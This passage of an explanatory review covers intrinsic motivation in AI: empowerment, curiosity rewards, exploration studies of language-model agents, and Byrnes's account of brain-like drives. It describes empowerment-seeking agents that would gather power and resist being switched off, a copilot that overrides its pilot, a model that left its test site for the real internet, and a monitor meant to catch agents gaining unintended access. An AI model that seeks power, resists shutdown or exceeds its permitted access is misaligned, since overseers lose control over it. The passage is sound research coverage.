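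Mohamed and Rezende first tried the method in mazes and rooms with at most 400 states, where they could check it against the exact calculation. Its map of empowerment, computed from images, was almost the same as the exact one. Empowerment was highest in the middle of an open room, at the center of a cross-shaped room and near the door between two rooms.

The next experiments used changing worlds that were too large for the exact method. Empowerment was highest around a key until the agent had it, and then highest near the door. The agent built a wall when lava flowed toward it, and in a physics simulation it learned to escape a predator. It got no reward for surviving, but lava or a predator would have taken away its options. All these worlds were very simple, and in the changing ones there was no exact answer to compare with the estimates.

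Continuous worlds need a different shortcut, because a perfectly precise sensor could distinguish infinitely many outcomes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes one that treats small changes in action as having proportional effects and adds noise to the sensor, which keeps the capacity finite. The designer also chooses which parts of the world the sensor covers, which determines what the agent will try to control.

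The designer must also choose a time horizon. All of Mohamed and Rezende's agents looked five steps ahead, so anything beyond that had no influence on their empowerment. With a horizon of one step, the middle of a small locked room gives the same empowerment as an open field. A very long horizon can be just as uninformative, a problem that Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods" in their review, *Empowerment*. In a maze of 100 squares, an agent with enough time to get anywhere has an empowerment of log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits on every square, so it has no reason to prefer one to another.

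Most early work also assumed that the agent fixes its sequence of actions in advance. This underestimates the empowerment of an agent that can adjust to what happens. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) uses a version in which each action may depend on everything that has happened so far.

### Control without curiosity

An open square in a maze has an empowerment of 2.32 bits on the agent's first visit and still has it on the thousandth, when information gain and learning progress have fallen to zero. An agent that seeks empowerment can therefore stay in a place where it has nothing left to learn. It can also stay where it knows very little, as long as it has plenty of options. For this reason, Salge and colleagues regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity rather than a competitor.

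Empowerment and curiosity may need each other, because an agent can't calculate its options until it knows what its actions do. Gruaz and colleagues compared six intrinsic rewards, including a simplified form of empowerment that the agent computed from a model of the environment it had to learn from scratch. With few exceptions, either information gain or novelty did better than empowerment on each measure of exploration.

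Evidence that people or animals seek empowerment is limited. Klyubin and colleagues suggested that evolution would favor such a drive because an individual can't learn from its own death, and a general preference for having options could guide it while it is alive. Salge and colleagues present this as a hypothesis that research had not yet established, and they propose only that organisms behave as if they were maximizing empowerment. Gruaz and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Brändle and colleagues in which a model based on empowerment successfully described how people explored. The examples of money and status add little evidence, since a chimpanzee might want status only because it has led to food and mates.

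### Power as the goal

In everyday language, power is the ability to bring about whichever outcome one chooses. Empowerment measures almost exactly this, so an agent that maximizes its own empowerment seeks power by definition. For an agent with some other goal, power is a means. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Alexander Turner and colleagues suggesting that most reward functions favor keeping future choices open. An agent with one of those reward functions could still give up its options once they stopped serving its goal, but for an empowerment maximizer, having options is the goal.

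An agent driven by empowerment would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Klyubin and colleagues point out that a dead agent has zero empowerment because all its actions have the same effect. The same is true of a machine that is switched off. A curious agent might also gather resources or avoid shutdown, but only because this would help it learn.

The definition contains some limits. Because empowerment is a logarithm, going from one million possible outcomes to two million adds 1 bit, the same as going from one to two. The agent also gains nothing once it can produce every outcome it can perceive, and an agent that perceives only its position on a grid gains nothing from money. But these limits depend on the agent's sensors and planning horizon, and a capable general-purpose agent would presumably have broad senses and plan far ahead.

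Whether an agent's pursuit of empowerment would harm others depends on the situation. Salge and colleagues describe research by Capdepuy on several agents that each maximize their own empowerment in a shared world. In some cases, one agent could gain empowerment only by reducing another's, while in others all the agents ended up with high empowerment even though each acted selfishly.

Researchers have begun to measure empowerment in agents built on language models. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used a variant called *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between the actions an agent actually takes and the states that follow. This can differ greatly from what the agent could achieve. An agent that always reacts to a situation in the same way has zero effective empowerment there, however many options it has. Song and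 colleagues gave their agents many different goals, which made their actions vary.

In one test, an agent using GPT-4o had to find a username and password on a hidden page to log in to a shopping site's administration panel. It succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. Mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative score is an approximation error. The measuring system had been given no information that logging in mattered. Song and colleagues suggest that a monitor could use such jumps in the score to notice when an agent gains more access than its operators intended.

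The monitor would make mistakes, though. One model scored too high on a set of tasks because in 40 percent of its runs it left the test site and browsed the real internet. In a customer-service test, weak models got high scores by inventing invalid commands, which produced a variety of error messages. The measurements also don't show that language models want power. The agent that logged in did so because its task required it.

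### Empowering people instead

The same formula can apply to someone else's options. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed rewarding an assistant for the empowerment of the person it helps:

assistant's reward = ordinary reward + c × the person's empowerment

The ordinary reward covers things like avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of the second term. This approach is appealing because the assistant can clear the path and let the person decide where to go, without having to guess what they want.

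Du and colleagues tested this on a grid where a simulated person stood in the center with a heavy block on each side. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see the person's goal. They compared it with assistants that inferred the goal from the person's movements:

| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, including the right one | 100% | 2.57 |
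| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Infers the goal from all squares | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes the person's empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that inferred goals failed when they put a block on top of the true goal. Maximizing empowerment avoided this mistake but took longer, so it is most useful when the assistant has little idea what the person wants.

In a second experiment, 20 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an automatic copilot that wasn't given the location of the landing site. They succeeded 17 percent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 percent with one that also received an empowerment bonus. They found parts of the task easier with the second copilot but did not report a significantly greater sense of control. When Du and colleagues made the bonus too large, the copilot overrode the pilot and hovered, because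 landing ends the flight and removes every other option.

The bonus in this experiment only roughly approximated empowerment. The program simulated ten random flights from each position and measured how widely their endpoints varied. This measure cannot distinguish control from chance, so it could favor places that are merely unpredictable.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduced a better estimate of the person's empowerment. One network scores how likely a future state is given the person's latest action, and another scores it without knowing the action. The difference between the scores shows how much the action mattered. The researchers tested the method in Overcooked, a cooking game, using a program trained to imitate human players in place of a person. In a cramped kitchen, the program and the assistant together scored 91 on average, compared with 69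 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used Du and colleagues' method.

The same paper proves that a person's effective empowerment sets a minimum for the average reward they can expect. The proof assumes a long horizon, a world in which every state is reachable, and a person whose possible goals are spread evenly over all states. But real people care much more about some outcomes than others. The researchers give the example of a couple who decide to have a child, which leaves them fewer choices of vacation. An assistant that maximized their options might try to stop them. The researchers also warn that anyone could reverse the sign of the reward to build a machine that disempowers a chosen person.

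More recently, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language models, training coding assistants on an empowerment objective with about 4,000 examples. A simulated programmer solved more problems on the first attempt with these assistants than with any of the alternatives. However, the programmer was another language model, which may not value its independence as a person would.

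Helping one person can also disempower another. Yang and colleagues put a user, a bystander and an assistant in small grid worlds with movable boxes, and trained the assistant to increase the user's empowerment. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than with a reference assistant, such as one that acted at random. This happened in 27 to 96 percent of the worlds, depending on the conditions. The assistant's reward gave no weight to the bystander's options, so the harm was a side effect of helping the user. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, so a better objective might prevent much of the harm.

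Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose such an objective. They object that channel capacity has no clear connection to achieving goals, assumes that people make perfect use of their options, and offers no way to combine the power of several people. Their alternative starts with a wide range of goals a person might have. For each goal, the AI estimates the probability C that the person would achieve it, with a discount for delay, given how people really behave. The person's power is then:

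power = log₂(sum of C² over all possible goals)

Squaring the probabilities favors reliable options. Someone who is certain to achieve whichever of two goals they choose has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with a 50% chance of achieving whichever of four goals they choose has log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, although the probabilities add up to 2 in both cases. When the AI combines several people's scores, it gives the most weight to those with the least power, so it can't easily make up for one person's loss by giving more to someone who is already powerful.

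Heitzig and Potham argue that an AI with this objective would follow orders, accept correction and avoid irreversible changes. They have worked out the consequences only in simplified situations and leave large-scale tests to a companion paper. The AI would also need an accurate model of how people pursue each goal. This requires less than knowing what a particular person wants, but it brings back part of the problem Du and colleagues hoped to avoid.

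## How curious language models are

Designers built most of the curious agents described so far for mazes, games or simulated bodies, but the AI systems that most people use are large language models. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and then to follow instructions, solve problems and use tools. Training on text prediction doesn't reward curiosity, but a model could still come to act curiously. It could imitate curious people in its training text, learn to play a character whom its developers describe as curious, receive an exploration bonus during reinforcement learning, or learn to investigate because doing so helps it finish its tasks.

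Only the exploration bonus pays the model directly for exploring. An imitator should do roughly what the people in its text would have done.

### Imitation and character training

People write down their questions, hunches and failed experiments, so a model that predicts text well must be able to continue it as a curious person would. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, describe AI systems that already depend on this ability. These systems use a language model to identify interesting new problems, on the assumption that it has learned what people find interesting.

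But a model that has to choose its own tasks may just pick common ones. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave the small model Qwen3-4B a long-term memory, tools for reading and writing files, and an instruction to invent its own tasks. It wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker and a temperature converter, all common exercises in the text such models learn from. It looked through the files around it only if the researchers' instructions encouraged it to explore, and then it often reread the same ones. When a user asked for more novel tasks, it adjusted on the next run but did not save the request, so the effect soon wore off.

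This was an informal study of one small model, and Nachkov and colleagues think training could produce much better explorers. But the study illustrates a general weakness of imitation. Novelty depends on what an agent has already done, whereas a model that imitates its training text will tend to do what is common in that text.

Developers can also describe a character and train a model to fit it. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, lists curiosity among the traits the company wants Claude to have. OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care), none of which is curiosity. Listing a trait in such a document isn't evidence that a model has the corresponding drive. A model could learn to sound fascinated by a question without making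 any extra effort to answer it, so its behavior when it has a chance to find something out is better evidence.

### A bonus for unfamiliar answers

Much of the recent progress in mathematical reasoning comes from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program checks the final results. In a common version of this method, called GRPO, the training algorithm then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

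advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation in the group

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm makes the words in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely.

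This can narrow the range of solutions a model tries. Suppose it nearly always uses a familiar method and tries a better one only once in 100 answers. A group of 16 answers will contain no example of the better method 85 percent of the time. Training then strengthens the familiar method whenever it works, which makes the better one even rarer. Researchers call this loss of variety *entropy collapse*. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to training that favors what already works over looking for something better.

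They first tried to fix this by counting. Their program converted each chain of reasoning into a list of numbers, sorted the lists into cells and counted how many fell into each. Most chains ended up in the same few cells, because the numbers did not capture the differences between them.

Their main remedy uses the model's own probabilities. As a language model writes, it gives a probability to each word it might use next, so it is possible to measure how unusual an answer is by the model's own standards:

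surprise = −average of ln(probability of each word the model wrote)

If the model gave every word a probability of 90 percent, the surprise is about 0.1. At 67 percent it is 0.4. Dai and colleagues refer to this measure as perplexity, and they add it to the reward with a cap:

total reward = reward + w × min(|reward| / κ, α × surprise)

Here w is the weight of the bonus, α (alpha) scales the surprise, and κ (kappa) limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward. Without this limit, a model could collect the bonus by writing nonsense. The table shows what happens if w and α are 1, κ is 4, and a wrong answer earns −1.

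| Answer | Familiar (surprise 0.1) | Unusual (surprise 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | −0.90 | −0.75 |

Unusual correct answers earn the most reward, and confident mistakes earn the least. In ordinary training, the model's confidence gradually stopped indicating whether it was right, but with the bonus, it remained more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

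A second bonus is for a training method that uses another network, the *critic*, to estimate how much reward a partly written answer will lead to. Dai and colleagues trained several critics on different samples of the same data and rewarded the model for writing answers the critics disagreed on. This resembles the disagreement reward in Plan2Explore. The disagreement shrank during training, as a bonus based on visit counts would.

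Dai and colleagues tested both methods on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from 2025, with four sets of mathematics problems. The perplexity bonus raised the average score from 48.2 to 50.6 percent. Using 16 critics raised it from 46.5 to 48.6 percent, but two critics made almost no difference. The perplexity bonus helped more when the model had several tries, as one would expect if the bonus preserved a wider range of solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American high school competition, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.9 to 48.5 percent.

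The gains are modest. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the 2.5-point rise in the model's average score there is worth less than one problem. The bonus also helped only when it was temporary. When its weight stayed the same throughout training, the average score was 48.2 percent, no better than without the bonus. The best schedule kept the bonus strong at first and then removed it abruptly, so the last part of training rewarded only correct answers. Dai and colleagues used curiosity to teach the model mathematics, and their results give no reason to think that it stayed curious afterward.

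### Learning that investigation pays

A language model trained to complete tasks could learn to investigate without any bonus for doing so, because an agent that reads a program before changing it will usually do better. Engineers can also build this habit into the software around the model. *Curiosity Driven Knowledge Retrieval for Mobile Agents* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent with a "curiosity score". The model predicts the next screen, and the score rises when the prediction differs from what appears. Once the score for an app passes a threshold, the system looks up the app's documentation. This improved the success rate on a standard set of phone tasks by an average of six percentage points. Despite the score's name, the system seeks information only for its value in completing the task.

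*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models investigate when nobody has built in a trigger. The researchers planted a complete solution to each task where the agents were likely to come across it. In the programming tasks, the solution was in a file called "solution.sh" in the agent's working folder. In the everyday tasks, such as managing email, the help page listed a command described as returning the full solution. The researchers tested gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and versions of Command A Reasoning, all models from 2025.

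| Type of task | Runs in which the agent saw the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Working at a command line (Terminal-Bench) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| Email, notes and calendars (AppWorld) | Over 90% | At most 6.3% |

Engländer and colleagues checked whether the agents had ignored the solution because they suspected a trap or thought using it would be cheating. They had another language model read what the agents wrote after seeing the solution. In the runs where the agents did not use it, their reasoning never mentioned it. This does not fully rule out caution, because a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influence it. But when the researchers put the solution in the agents' instructions, the agents used it and solved many more tasks.

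Several changes made agents more likely to use the solution. gpt-oss-120b used it in 37 percent of command-line runs when it reasoned at length, compared with 11 percent when it reasoned briefly. Removing a special file-editing tool roughly doubled how often agents used solutions in the software tasks, perhaps because they had to look around more. Telling agents to investigate every file they found also helped. Even so, Engländer and colleagues report that agents ignored the solution in most runs, and three attempts to train them to stop ignoring it failed.

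As with the mathematics problems, narrow training made Command A Reasoning better at its usual approach and less likely to find another. A version trained on AppWorld tasks solved 44.2 percent of new ones on a single attempt, compared with 34.5 percent for a version trained on more varied command-line tasks. But with ten attempts, the second version did slightly better (69.0 against 65.8 percent) and was more likely to try the planted solution at least once (41.5 against 26.9 percent).

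An agent would have opened the file if it understood the value of information or was attracted to anything unexpected. In most runs, these models showed neither kind of curiosity.

### Games without instructions

The strongest models of late 2026 do much better on a test that requires exploration. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. The player has to try actions, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning and then plan how to win. People can solve all the games.

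Early results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark looked poor. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's surprise in July when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already solved open problems in mathematics, scored low. The score tripled when the test software let the model keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official ranking had got past the first.

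ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the model from September 2026. It scored 62.7 percent with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes the model selects, and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. By November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had become the first model to reach 100 percent, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, adds that this score also depended on the special setup.

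The model had to explore the games and work out the rules itself, though the headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the surrounding software (the "harness"). The harness does account for the gap between the two scores, since the model was the same. It preserved the model's reasoning, which let the model build on what it had found, but it didn't tell the model which actions to try or what they meant.

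GPT-6 Astra also explored efficiently, using fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. ARC Prize attributes much of its success to how it turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, with its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. With the standard software, raising the reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased the score from 38.6 percent to 62.7 percent. The cost fell from about $48,000 to $26,000 because the model needed fewer moves.

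These results show that a language model can now explore an unfamiliar world very well when it has a goal there. They provide much less evidence about whether it has a drive for knowledge. An agent that valued exploration for its own sake would probably have used more actions, as Sutton's maze learner did when it kept leaving a good route to check other squares. GPT-6 Astra used few actions, which looks more like an accurate sense of the value of information than a drive for knowledge. We also can't tell how far models have improved since the planted-solution experiment, because no model took both tests and the tasks have little in common.

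### Choosing what to learn

Every test so far gave the model a task or at least a game to win. Molinaro and colleagues looked at what models do when they can choose their own goals. In their game, the player is an apprentice alchemist who picks one of six potions and then tries to brew it by adding ingredients in the right order. Three things make the game useful for studying curiosity:

- Some potions need two ingredients and others need four, so players can choose how hard a goal to attempt.
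- Some recipes share a hidden structure, so learning one can help with another.
- After 144 free choices, players take a surprise test on all six potions and on two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others.

The researchers compared 175 people with five models, each of which played 50 games in text form. The people did not know about the test and got no extra pay or credit for learning recipes, so they probably tried to learn largely out of interest. They moved between potions, gradually worked out the recipes and then often practiced them in rotation. They brewed the chosen potion correctly 40 percent of the time during the free choices and 64 percent on the test.

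GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B beat people during the free choices, mostly by finding a recipe that worked and brewing the same potion repeatedly, but then did much worse on the test. Both preferred the easier potions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also favored easy potions and repetition, but it performed poorly throughout. It improved when the researchers replaced the potions with acrobatic moves. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments to imitate people, also performed poorly and switched goals more often than people did.

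Gemini 2.5 Pro was the exception. It chose easy potions and repeated its goals about as often as people did, and it was the only model that practiced recipes in rotation in the main experiment. It got nearly everything right on the test of the six potions, so it had learned far more than it needed to keep brewing successfully. However, its games varied much less than those of different people.

An agent rewarded for learning progress would leave a potion once it had mastered the recipe, so GPT-5's behavior is poor evidence of such a drive. But that behavior may have come from treating success as the goal, since GPT-5 was trained to complete tasks and the game showed players whether each attempt had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro may likewise have treated learning every recipe as an apprentice's job. GPT-5 also ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment. Asking it to think step by step improved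 its test performance but barely changed its choice of potions. Telling the models to act like the human participants also made little consistent difference.

All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Molinaro and colleagues also tested a newer model, GPT-5.4, on the on-screen game that people had played and reached the same conclusions. They did not test the models that later mastered ARC-AGI-3.

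### Measuring progress within a conversation

A model can follow its own learning progress only if it can tell what it has learned. Language models can learn from the text they are given without any change to their weights, which researchers call *in-context learning*. For example, a model that reads the results of several moves in an unfamiliar game may predict the next result better. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) asked in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* whether this ability could supply a curiosity reward without the slow retraining that measuring learning progress usually requires.

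Their method uses two networks. One is a predictor that has already learned to learn in context and no longer changes. The other chooses actions and receives this reward for each observation:

reward = accuracy of later predictions with the observation − accuracy with the observation hidden

The reward is large when an observation helps the predictor with everything that follows. Random noise that doesn't affect later events gives no reward on average.

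Elmoznino and colleagues proved that this reward cannot match information gain in every case. If actions change the state of the world, an observation can improve the next prediction without teaching the agent how the world works. For instance, seeing a ball at the top of a ramp helps an agent predict where the ball will be a moment later, even if the agent already knows all about ramps. The agent is still rewarded as if it had learned something about how the world works. The proof covers any reward that depends on a finite number of the predictor's probabilities, so a cleverer formula of the same kind would not solve the problem.

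The method does work when each trial is a separate experiment whose result doesn't depend on the previous one. Elmoznino and colleagues tested it on three such problems: estimating an unknown mathematical function, breaking the secret code in the game Mastermind, and discovering how potions transform stones. They made some of the results random, for example by replacing one color in the player's Mastermind guesses with random colors. Agents rewarded for surprise then learned less than agents that acted at random, which is the noisy TV problem. But those rewarded for improving later predictions still did well.

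The predictors in these experiments were small networks trained for each problem. Elmoznino and colleagues warn that large language models often give poorly calibrated probabilities, which would distort the reward. Their results also show that in-context learning does not by itself make an agent curious, because they had to train a separate network to seek the improvement.

### Sampling and investigating

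*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of what researchers call exploration in language models is only variation, because asking a model for many answers, or making its choice of words more random, changes what it writes but not what it knows. In the paper's example, an agent studying a new material could generate many hypotheses and test them in any order. A curious agent would predict what each experiment would show if each hypothesis were true, then run the experiment that would best tell the hypotheses apart.

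In their November 2026 paper, they propose that a curious agent must meet four requirements:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve because of what it observes during the task.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the original observations are no longer in front of it.

A fifth applies to agents with no assigned subject, which must also decide for themselves what to investigate.

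By this standard, the perplexity bonus is not curiosity, because it measures how unusual the model's own writing is and makes no prediction about the world. Agents that store notes on their past failures also don't qualify if they never choose an action to learn from it. But Amayuelas and colleagues think the first four requirements are achievable. They cite WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about its environment, revises them as results come in and seeks observations that the hypotheses predict badly.

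Amayuelas and colleagues accept that in-context learning may meet the first two requirements but say it doesn't meet the others on its own. The fourth seems too strict for a test of curiosity because it concerns memory rather than motivation. A person with severe amnesia can still be curious. And GPT-6 Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 is hard to describe as mere sampling, since it worked out the rules of new games from its own moves and used them to plan. It is less clear from its scores whether it chose any of those moves in order to learn. Amayuelas and colleagues also say that when the relevant computation happens inside a network, we should conclude that nobody has yet demonstrated curiosity, which leaves open whether the system has it.

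They propose behavioral experiments that could settle this. To test the third requirement, researchers would offer an agent several actions about equally useful for its task and see whether it prefers the most informative one. If it does, they would remove the signal thought to make it curious and check whether the preference disappears.

Even this test would not show that a model values knowledge for its own sake, because the information could still help with its task. To show that, the model would have to give something up for information it could not use, as the monkeys did. None of the experiments above tested this. The planted solutions and the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games were useful to the models, and the alchemists gave up only the chance to brew a familiar potion again.

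## Whether curiosity is easier to copy than social drives, and why

Language models got whatever curiosity they have from human writing and from training on tasks, without anyone copying the drive from a brain. Steven Byrnes considers a different kind of AI, one that would learn much as a brain does and whose drives would be the ones its programmers wrote into its reward function. He uses his account of the brain to predict which human drives those programmers will include.

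Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and a part that steers the learning. The learning part makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, so its output is useless at first and improves only through experience. The steering part is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes specify most of its circuits, some of which produce the rewards that the learning part learns to obtain. On this account, humans and squirrels have similar learning parts, but humans come to care about status and squirrels about burying nuts because their steering parts reward different things.

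The steering part also has its own senses. A dark shape that grows overhead often means a hawk, and a mouse has to run the first time it sees one. The visual cortex may learn to represent such shapes, but the genes cannot specify in advance which of its neurons will represent them. The mouse relies on a separate visual center in the brainstem, which can detect a few kinds of threat without learning.

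In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes says that most evolutionary psychologists would probably deny that the cortex learns from scratch, and that other researchers compare it to a network that evolution has already trained. If they are right, and the cortex has an inborn concept of another person, genes could attach a reward directly to that concept, and social drives might be simpler than Byrnes supposes.

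### Drives a capable mind may need

Byrnes sorts the drives that a steering part could contain into three groups.

| Group | Byrnes's examples | In people | In brain-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives that general intelligence may need | Curiosity; perhaps a pull toward human speech and activity | Yes | Yes |
| Other human drives | Sympathy, guilt, loyalty, a sense of justice; also hunger, pain, disgust and awe | Usually, but they vary | Only if researchers work out how they operate and persuade developers to add them |
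| Invented drives | Raising a bank balance; inventing a better solar cell | No | Yes, because they are the obvious way to get a job done |

He expects developers to reproduce the learning part, give it curiosity and add a drive invented for the job at hand. He thinks they would leave sympathy until later, if they added it at all.

The table sorts drives by whether a capable mind needs them, not by how hard they are to copy. It groups hunger with sympathy, although a battery gauge can give a robot a version of hunger.

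Byrnes argues mainly from human cases that a capable mind can do without the usual social drives. He describes high-functioning sociopaths who understand science, language and other people and carry out elaborate plans, but lack much of the ordinary concern for others. They can say correctly what honor or justice requires without wanting to act on it. He also mentions people with autism or schizophrenia, whose social instincts he thinks differ in other ways, and a patient without an amygdala who has almost no negative social emotions. All these people have general intelligence, so no single set of social drives seems essential to it.

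This is good evidence about what a single adult mind can do, but weaker evidence about how minds become capable. A person without sympathy still grows up among people who have it, and learns language and science that many cooperating people built. Byrnes also grants that sociopaths keep some social instincts, since they are more interested in manipulating people than in manipulating toys.

Byrnes has no matching evidence from people who lack curiosity. His case for putting it in the first group rests partly on machines, especially the agents that needed a curiosity reward to make progress in Montezuma's Revenge. But Go-Explore later did much better without a curiosity reward, so it is less clear that an agent must find exploration rewarding. Byrnes also thinks developers could probably switch the drive off once an agent knows enough about the world.

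Some social motives may not need a drive of their own either. High status gives an animal more options, so an agent that seeks empowerment could learn to want status, just as it could learn to want a key. It might also learn to treat others well to win allies. Byrnes does not count this as caring about them, because the agent would stop treating them well once the alliance was no longer useful.

### What each reward has to measure

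Curiosity is easier to copy than kindness in one practical respect, because the learner already holds most of what the reward depends on. Barto points out that novelty and surprise depend on an agent's own memories, beliefs and knowledge. A programmer can read these directly from the machine. The table compares the count bonus that Strehl and Littman analyzed with an attempt to reward an agent when a friend is doing well.

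| Line of the program | Count bonus | Reward for a friend's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the subject | Read the current state and action | Pick out the friend from everything the agent perceives |
| 2. Measure it | Look up n, the number of times the agent has taken this action here | Estimate how well the friend is doing |
| 3. Keep a record | Add 1 to n | Keep track of the same friend, even when the friend is out of sight |
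| 4. Pay the reward | β / √n | w × estimated wellbeing |

In the left column, line 1 adds no work, because an agent needs the current state and action to learn at all. Lines 2 and 3 use a stored number. In the right column, only line 4 is easy. No sensor measures wellbeing, so a programmer would have to substitute something like a smile detector. The agent could then earn its reward from photographs of smiling people, or by keeping the friend amused while the friend's life got much worse.

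Even when states are images that never repeat, a curious program doesn't need to know what the images mean. Random network distillation works with meaningless numbers, because any consistent label is enough to tell familiar images from new ones. A program with a social drive, such as concern for a friend, couldn't use those numbers to tell whether the friend was well.

Curiosity rewards can go wrong too, as the noisy TV problem shows. But a designer can compare a novelty signal with the true number of visits to a state, as researchers did with the chicken in Freeway. Social drives are harder to check because nobody has an equally exact record of how a friend's life is going.

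Ease of computation therefore separates drives that concern the agent's own condition, including hunger, from drives that concern someone else's.

### How a brain might pick out a friend

Human brains evidently solve this problem somehow. An Asterisk essay on Byrnes's theory gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist you admire. The bad feeling comes largely from the steering part, but nothing there represents "scientist" or "admiration". Those concepts form in the learning part, and the genes can't specify where.

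Byrnes proposes that the brain contains many small predictors, which he calls Thought Assessors. Each learns to predict one reaction of the steering part from whatever the learning part is currently representing. The essay explains the idea with laughter:

1. Inborn circuits make a baby laugh when it detects a little danger but is basically safe, as when someone tickles it.
2. A predictor receives signals from many neurons in the learning part and tries to anticipate the laughter. Connections that help it do so survive, and the rest weaken.
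3. As the child acquires more abstract concepts, the predictor starts to respond to jokes and awkward moments as well as tickling.
4. These predictions feed back to the steering part, so a learned concept can set off an inborn reaction.

Concern for friends could develop by the same route, for example from an inborn reaction to the sound of crying. The genes, or a programmer who copied the arrangement, would have to specify only crude detectors for things like faces and voices and the right reactions to them, not what a friend is. But the right reactions may be hard to find. If crying is just unpleasant to hear, the listener has as much reason to leave the room as to help.

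Some evidence supports parts of this theory. Asterisk reports that experiments with tickled rats have revealed circuits of the kind Byrnes expects for laughter. It also reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animals to seek company. Byrnes adds that other small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus control parenting and aggression.

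These findings indicate that the steering part helps produce social behavior, but they do not show that the predictors exist. According to the essay, Byrnes's hypotheses about particular social instincts are not yet complete, either as biology or as algorithms. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which suggests that a faithful copy would be difficult. An engineer might manage with a few of the most important circuits, but nobody knows which ones they are.

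### Social rewards that have worked

In simulated groups, researchers have been building social rewards for years. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, gave agents simple versions of envy and guilt, adapted from a formula in behavioral economics:

adjusted reward = own reward − envy × (average amount by which others are ahead) − guilt × (average amount by which the agent is ahead)

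Each average covers all the other players, counting as zero anyone who isn't ahead of the agent (for envy) or behind it (for guilt). Suppose an agent has 10 points and its four companions have 6 each. It is ahead by 4 on average, so a guilt weight of 0.05 subtracts 0.2, leaving 9.8. If the agent has 6 points and the others have 10, an envy weight of 5 subtracts 20, leaving −14. These weights gave the best results. Because players score at different moments, the agents compared running totals in which older rewards counted for less.

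Hughes and colleagues tested the agents in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, and clearing waste earns no reward. Ordinary agents failed to cooperate. When all five agents had the guilt term, two of them regularly cleaned and the group collected many more apples.

In Harvest, apples never grow back in an area that the players have stripped bare. One agent with the envy term was enough to protect the supply, because it fined players who took too much. This was very wasteful, since each fine deducted 50 points from the target and 1 point from the agent that imposed it.

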